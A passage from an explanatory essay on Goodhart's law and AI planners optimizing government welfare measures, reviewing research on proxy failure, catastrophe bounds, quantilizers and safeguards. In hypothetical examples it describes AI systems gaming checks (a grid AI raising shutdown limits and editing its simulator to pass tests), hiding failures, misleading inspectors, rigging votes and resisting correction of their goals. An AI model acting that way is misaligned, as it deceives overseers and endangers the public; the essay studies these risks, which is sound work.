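History is also more encouraging than the theorems. Governments have pursued GDP growth for decades, and on Jones and Klenow's measure, welfare grew faster than income in their 13 countries, mainly because people lived longer. But those governments also cared about health for its own sake, so this is evidence about pursuing GDP as one goal among several, not as the only goal of a powerful optimizer.

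### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this phrase in a 2019 essay on how AI could go badly wrong without any sudden catastrophe. He starts by observing that some goals are easy to pursue by trial and error because the results are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it increases society's power to achieve easily measured goals faster than its power to achieve goals that are hard to measure.

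At first, the proxies track what people want, and people notice and repair them when they fail. But as AI systems run more of the economy and government, fewer people understand what is happening, and the systems get better at influencing the people who judge them. A police force run by such systems might make citizens feel safe by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People gradually lose the ability to change course, even though every measure they look at may be improving.

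Facebook is a small example of how repairs to a proxy can stop. Its proxy was meaningful social interactions, and Zuckerberg would not limit reshares further if that significantly reduced them, so by then Facebook was judging changes to the proxy by the proxy itself.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue convincingly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will turn harmful. That would require knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed, and therefore having a mathematical description of the true objective, which designers lack. Maier and colleagues also argue that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, because so many things can go wrong that the proxy does not constrain. This claim is less secure, because not knowing how heavy the tail of the error distribution is does not show that it is heavy. *Consequentialist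 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a high probability of catastrophe more formally, for an agent that optimizes over a very large range of outcomes.

Christiano's argument depends on measurement falling behind optimization, which might not happen. Software that helps a ministry find weak points in the accounts could also help auditors find them, as computers already do for the Chinese tax authority. But better auditing mainly helps against falsification, and does much less about neglect or about people whom the system has persuaded.

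The evidence also conflicts on whether more capable optimizers do more damage. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks switched abruptly to a policy with a worse true score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one chatbot exploited the proxy no more than another a fifth of its size, and their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from their original behaviour. The experiments compared only two sizes, and neither chatbot could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

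## Safeguards: what limits the damage and what each costs

Nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will turn harmful, so a government that uses one needs a way to limit the damage. It could measure more things, optimize less aggressively, make the measure harder to game, or refuse to maximize any measure.

### From a dashboard back to a score

When a measure leaves things out, the obvious remedy is to measure more of them. Manheim gives the example of a school scored half on reading and half on arithmetic, so that science and art count for nothing. Adding even a rough measure of time spent on art makes it harder to abolish art lessons. But extra measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them. Testing pupils in ten subjects instead of two does nothing to stop cheating in exams, and it takes more time away from lessons.

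A minister can look at the UN's dashboard of 31 indicators and form an overall judgement, but an AI planner needs a rule for choosing between, say, better health and less loneliness. The rule can be a limit on how far each indicator may fall, or a set of weights, which turns the dashboard back into a composite index.

Bad weights can do as much harm as leaving something out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates. A planner with such a proxy wastes nothing, because it ends in a state where no good can increase without another decreasing. But Cross and colleagues prove that for every such state, including those people value far less than others, some proxy of this kind leads the planner there. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant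 and has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The earlier example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) shows how wrong the weights have to be. True value is x + y, and limited resources restrict the planner to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

| Weight on x for each unit of weight on y | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
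| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness does very little harm, but multiplying it by 19 is as bad as ignoring beauty. Errors of that size are possible in practice. By Ravallion's figures, the 2010 version of the HDI valued a year of life, relative to income, nearly 40 times as highly in the richest country as in Zimbabwe. Cross and colleagues show only that harmful weights exist, not how likely anyone is to choose them.

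### Minimum levels

Designers can set a floor under each good instead of assigning weights, so nobody has to decide how much happiness a unit of beauty is worth. If beauty may not fall below 3, a planner that maximizes only happiness ends with 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty, a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. The floor doesn't have to be precise, since any floor between 2 and 4 gives a total of at least 6.

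But the floor works only if someone can measure beauty. If inspectors record it as 3 when it is 1, the total falls to 5.17. The planner has a reason to mislead them, because every unit of beauty it gives up frees resources for happiness. A third good with no floor would have no protection.

Limits also tend to become targets. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines began to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could, so some crews may now work longer than they did before the rules. A planner would treat a floor the same way, keeping beauty at exactly 3 and leaving no margin for bad luck or faulty measurements.

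### Catastrophe through competence

Even with floors and better weights, the planner searches as hard as it can for a high score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this search is the main danger. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them. Average life satisfaction and the HDI are such objectives.

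They define a catastrophe as any expected result below a chosen threshold between two baselines, so it need not mean extinction. The higher baseline is the best result that can be expected from an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the best result that can be expected from an agent that understands the world very well but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. This is much worse, because doing great harm takes skill. A superintelligent robot with a random goal, for example, might rearrange the world until nobody recognized it.

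Suppose an electricity company uses an AI to maintain the software that runs its grid, and scores it on the number of power cuts and on safety tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The AI therefore raises the limits that trigger a shutdown, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

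### How much a designer would have to specify

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits of information ≥ (1 / p) × D,

where D = t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b)).

Here t is the threshold for catastrophe, on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1, and b is the average result of skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half a standard deviation. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. Designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so when p is low they have to identify many acceptable ones as fallbacks.

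If t is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3 and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. No committee could write that much by hand, but it is small compared with the data that AI companies use for training. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. An outcome in their model is a complete record of what happens, which might take terabytes to describe, and designers might need millions or billions of them. The formula gives a number that large only if b is almost unimaginably small. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, the true requirement could be higher, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it is out of reach.

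The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is false for welfare, since anyone who knows that a famine in one province is bad can infer that a famine in the next would be too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. The agent generalizes perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance that it could reach a particular group. They argue that this ability to generalize would hardly help, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

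That argument is less convincing for broad groups. Suppose one group contained every future in which nobody goes hungry, and a capable planner could reach that group in half of the situations it might face. Then p would be at least 0.5, and with the same t and b the minimum could be less than 5 bits. Real preferences are more complicated, since two futures without hunger can differ in almost everything else. But the minimum depends heavily on how well AI systems generalize about what people value, which the theorem does not settle.

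Another assumption is that designers fix the objective before the agent learns about the world. A government could instead correct the objective over time, and the planner could ask people about cases it was unsure of. Marklund and colleagues think this might reduce the risk, but leave the question of when it works to future research. But Maier and colleagues argue that a capable agent may have a reason to resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve its current goal if someone changes that goal.

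### Enough optimization, but not too much

The same model has an encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They consider a planner that maximizes

λ × proxy − departure from uninformed behaviour,

where λ is the optimization pressure. However little information designers can convey about people's preferences, there is a proxy and a value of λ with which the planner does better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof requires only that some uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. In practice, developers can limit pressure by stopping training early or by penalizing departures from the base policy, as in the pandemic simulation.

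The result doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or the right λ. Maier and colleagues conclude from this kind of uncertainty that developers should leave a safety margin, either by stopping optimization well before they think harm might begin or by using a model too small to optimize any harder. Developers who do this forgo whatever good a little more optimization would have done, and nobody can calculate that loss either.

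Tests under mild pressure give only a rough idea of how far a measure can safely be optimized. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), different kinds of Goodhart effect tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with deliberate manipulation last. People who plan to game a measure also have a reason to wait until the trial is over.

Checking the objective can also fail. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, where people rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains collide. If an AI's objective gave the collision a 1 but was otherwise correct, it would match people's ratings for 75% of the settings, and the AI would still choose the collision. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to check.

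### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer is another way to limit pressure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes the idea, which came from the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. The system starts with a range of possible actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a human would be to take them. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, instead of always taking the best.

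An example shows why this helps. A government might plausibly adopt any of 1,000 policies. The true benefits of 999 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, and the proxy scores them accurately. The other policy would do 1,000 points of harm, but the proxy gives it the highest score.

| The planner picks at random from | Chance of disaster | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 policies | 0.1% | 4.0 |
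| Top half | 0.2% | 5.5 |
| Top quarter | 0.4% | 4.7 |
| Top 10% | 1% | −0.6 |
| Top 1% | 10% | −91 |
| The single best | 100% | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% can make any action at most ten times as likely as before, so it can raise the expected hidden harm at most tenfold. Here that harm rises from 1 point to 10. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden harm scores higher on the proxy. But the best cutoff depends on how bad the disaster is. If it does 1,000 points of harm, the planner should choose from roughly the top half, and a designer who didn't know about the disaster would probably set a much stricter cutoff.

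*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar result for false readings. An agent that picks at random among states with high readings loses little if only a few readings are false, while an ordinary learning agent may seek out the false ones. Picking at random would help less where many officials inflate their figures, as in China's provinces.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human players as the range of actions. In the hopping task, a one-legged robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop as far as possible without falling. An AI that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping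 task, and only with a cutoff of 1%. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theoretical guarantee didn't predict where quantilizers would do well. It holds only if there is a limit on how good an action's unmeasured effects can be. Without that limit, a few actions with huge hidden benefits could make human behaviour look safe on average, even if every high-scoring action did hidden harm. Of Carey's three tasks, only a pinball game met this condition, and quantilizers did no better than imitation in that game.

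A quantilizer's behaviour also depends on the range of actions it chooses from. One based on government policies will often neglect prisoners if governments routinely do so, and it will rarely find a good policy that no government would have considered. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize resources, because humans rarely do so on a large scale. This protection comes from the pattern of human behaviour rather than from the random choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers that start from a uniform range of options.

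Taylor also showed that quantilizers work badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three unusual decisions in a row and a quantilizer makes each ten times as likely, the disaster becomes 1,000 times as likely. A government makes thousands of decisions a year, so it would have to quantilize over whole plans instead of single steps. But there are few examples of whole plans to learn from.

### Measures that are harder to game

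Quantilizers change the planner but not the measure. Manheim focuses on the measure, which a government could keep secret, choose after officials have acted, or pick partly by lottery.

Suppose a mayor can spend £10 million on a trick that raises one indicator and wins the city a £15 million grant. If a lottery at the end of the year decides which of three indicators will determine the grant, the trick wins only £5 million on average, less than it costs. A mayor who improves all three still wins the grant. Keeping the choice of indicators secret works similarly, because officials who don't know what will count have to look after everything that might. Secrecy can therefore reduce neglect as well as cheating, but it can't protect anything nobody knows how to measure.

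These methods have drawbacks, especially for governments, which have to be fair and open about how they reward people. Officials can work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, and the people who know it may leak it. Choosing the measure afterwards delays feedback and lets whoever chooses it favour their friends. Manheim suggests leaving only some details open, such as the weights, and having someone with no stake in the result choose them. People can catch tricks that a formula misses, but they also reward flattery.

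An AI planner would weaken most of these protections. It could infer a hidden measure from thousands of past rewards, and a lottery over three indicators would not deter it if it could easily fake all three. But AI could also help designers imagine, before they introduce a measure, how people might cheat on it, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. It would still be difficult to block the cheating without writing rules so detailed that a good teacher, for example, has no time to plan lessons.

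Independent statisticians are another safeguard, provided that, unlike the World Bank, they have nothing to gain from a false figure. Independence from an AI planner would also require denying it access to the computers that hold the data.

A government could also check the planner's results against a measure hidden from the planner. The second score in the pandemic simulation exposed harm that the proxy missed, and a national survey of loneliness could do the same for a planner trained to raise incomes. But if officials test 1,000 planners and keep the one with the best loneliness result, they are optimizing that survey too, and may just pick the luckiest one. The check stays useful for longer if they use it only to decide whether to stop a planner. Even then, every decision to stop one and train another reveals something about the hidden measure.

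### Informing people instead of maximizing a score

*Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) argues that research on wellbeing should inform citizens and help them choose better institutions, instead of giving the government a score to maximize. For example, Stutzer and a colleague found that European smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied with their lives where a comprehensive smoking ban was in place. Voters can weigh that finding against the freedom to smoke in a bar.

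Stutzer argues that people care about how governments make decisions as well as about the results. If officials simply maximize reported satisfaction, he says, citizens become "metric stations" that supply data and have no say. He cites an experiment in which 49 Indonesian villages chose development projects either through representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to much the same projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

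This is good evidence that process matters, but weaker evidence against maximizing. A planner maximizing the villagers' reported satisfaction would hold votes, because votes raised it. The planner might also rig those votes, since the villagers would probably have been just as satisfied with a rigged vote as long as they didn't find out.

Stutzer's other objections are harder for a planner to address. Some people get used to losses more easily than others, so a planner that maximized total satisfaction might tax them more heavily. Whether that is fair is a question of values, which satisfaction surveys can't settle. A planner can also misjudge how policies affect one another. Removing the stigma of unemployment would make unemployed people more satisfied, but the stigma may push people to look for work, which helps a country afford generous benefits.

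Layard and the economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel take the opposite view, that a government considering a new regulation should add up its effects on everyone's happiness. They have a point, because governments must compare policies somehow. A ministry with £1 million to spend has to choose between programmes, and if it doesn't compare their effects on wellbeing, it may favour whoever lobbies hardest.

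The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Stutzer accepts comparing projects by wellbeing gained per pound. He prefers this to converting wellbeing into money because it avoids having to estimate how much income affects satisfaction, which is difficult. But he rejects tying decisions directly to the result. He hopes people will keep answering surveys honestly if their answers are only one of several things politicians consider.

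It may be hard to keep a measure in that advisory role. Manheim describes a British reading test for six-year-olds that researchers had found useful for identifying children who needed help. The government soon used it to judge schools and teachers instead. The same could happen with an AI system that only ranked policies for ministers. If ministers almost always adopted the top-ranked policy, the score used for the ranking would be a target again, even though they still signed every decision.
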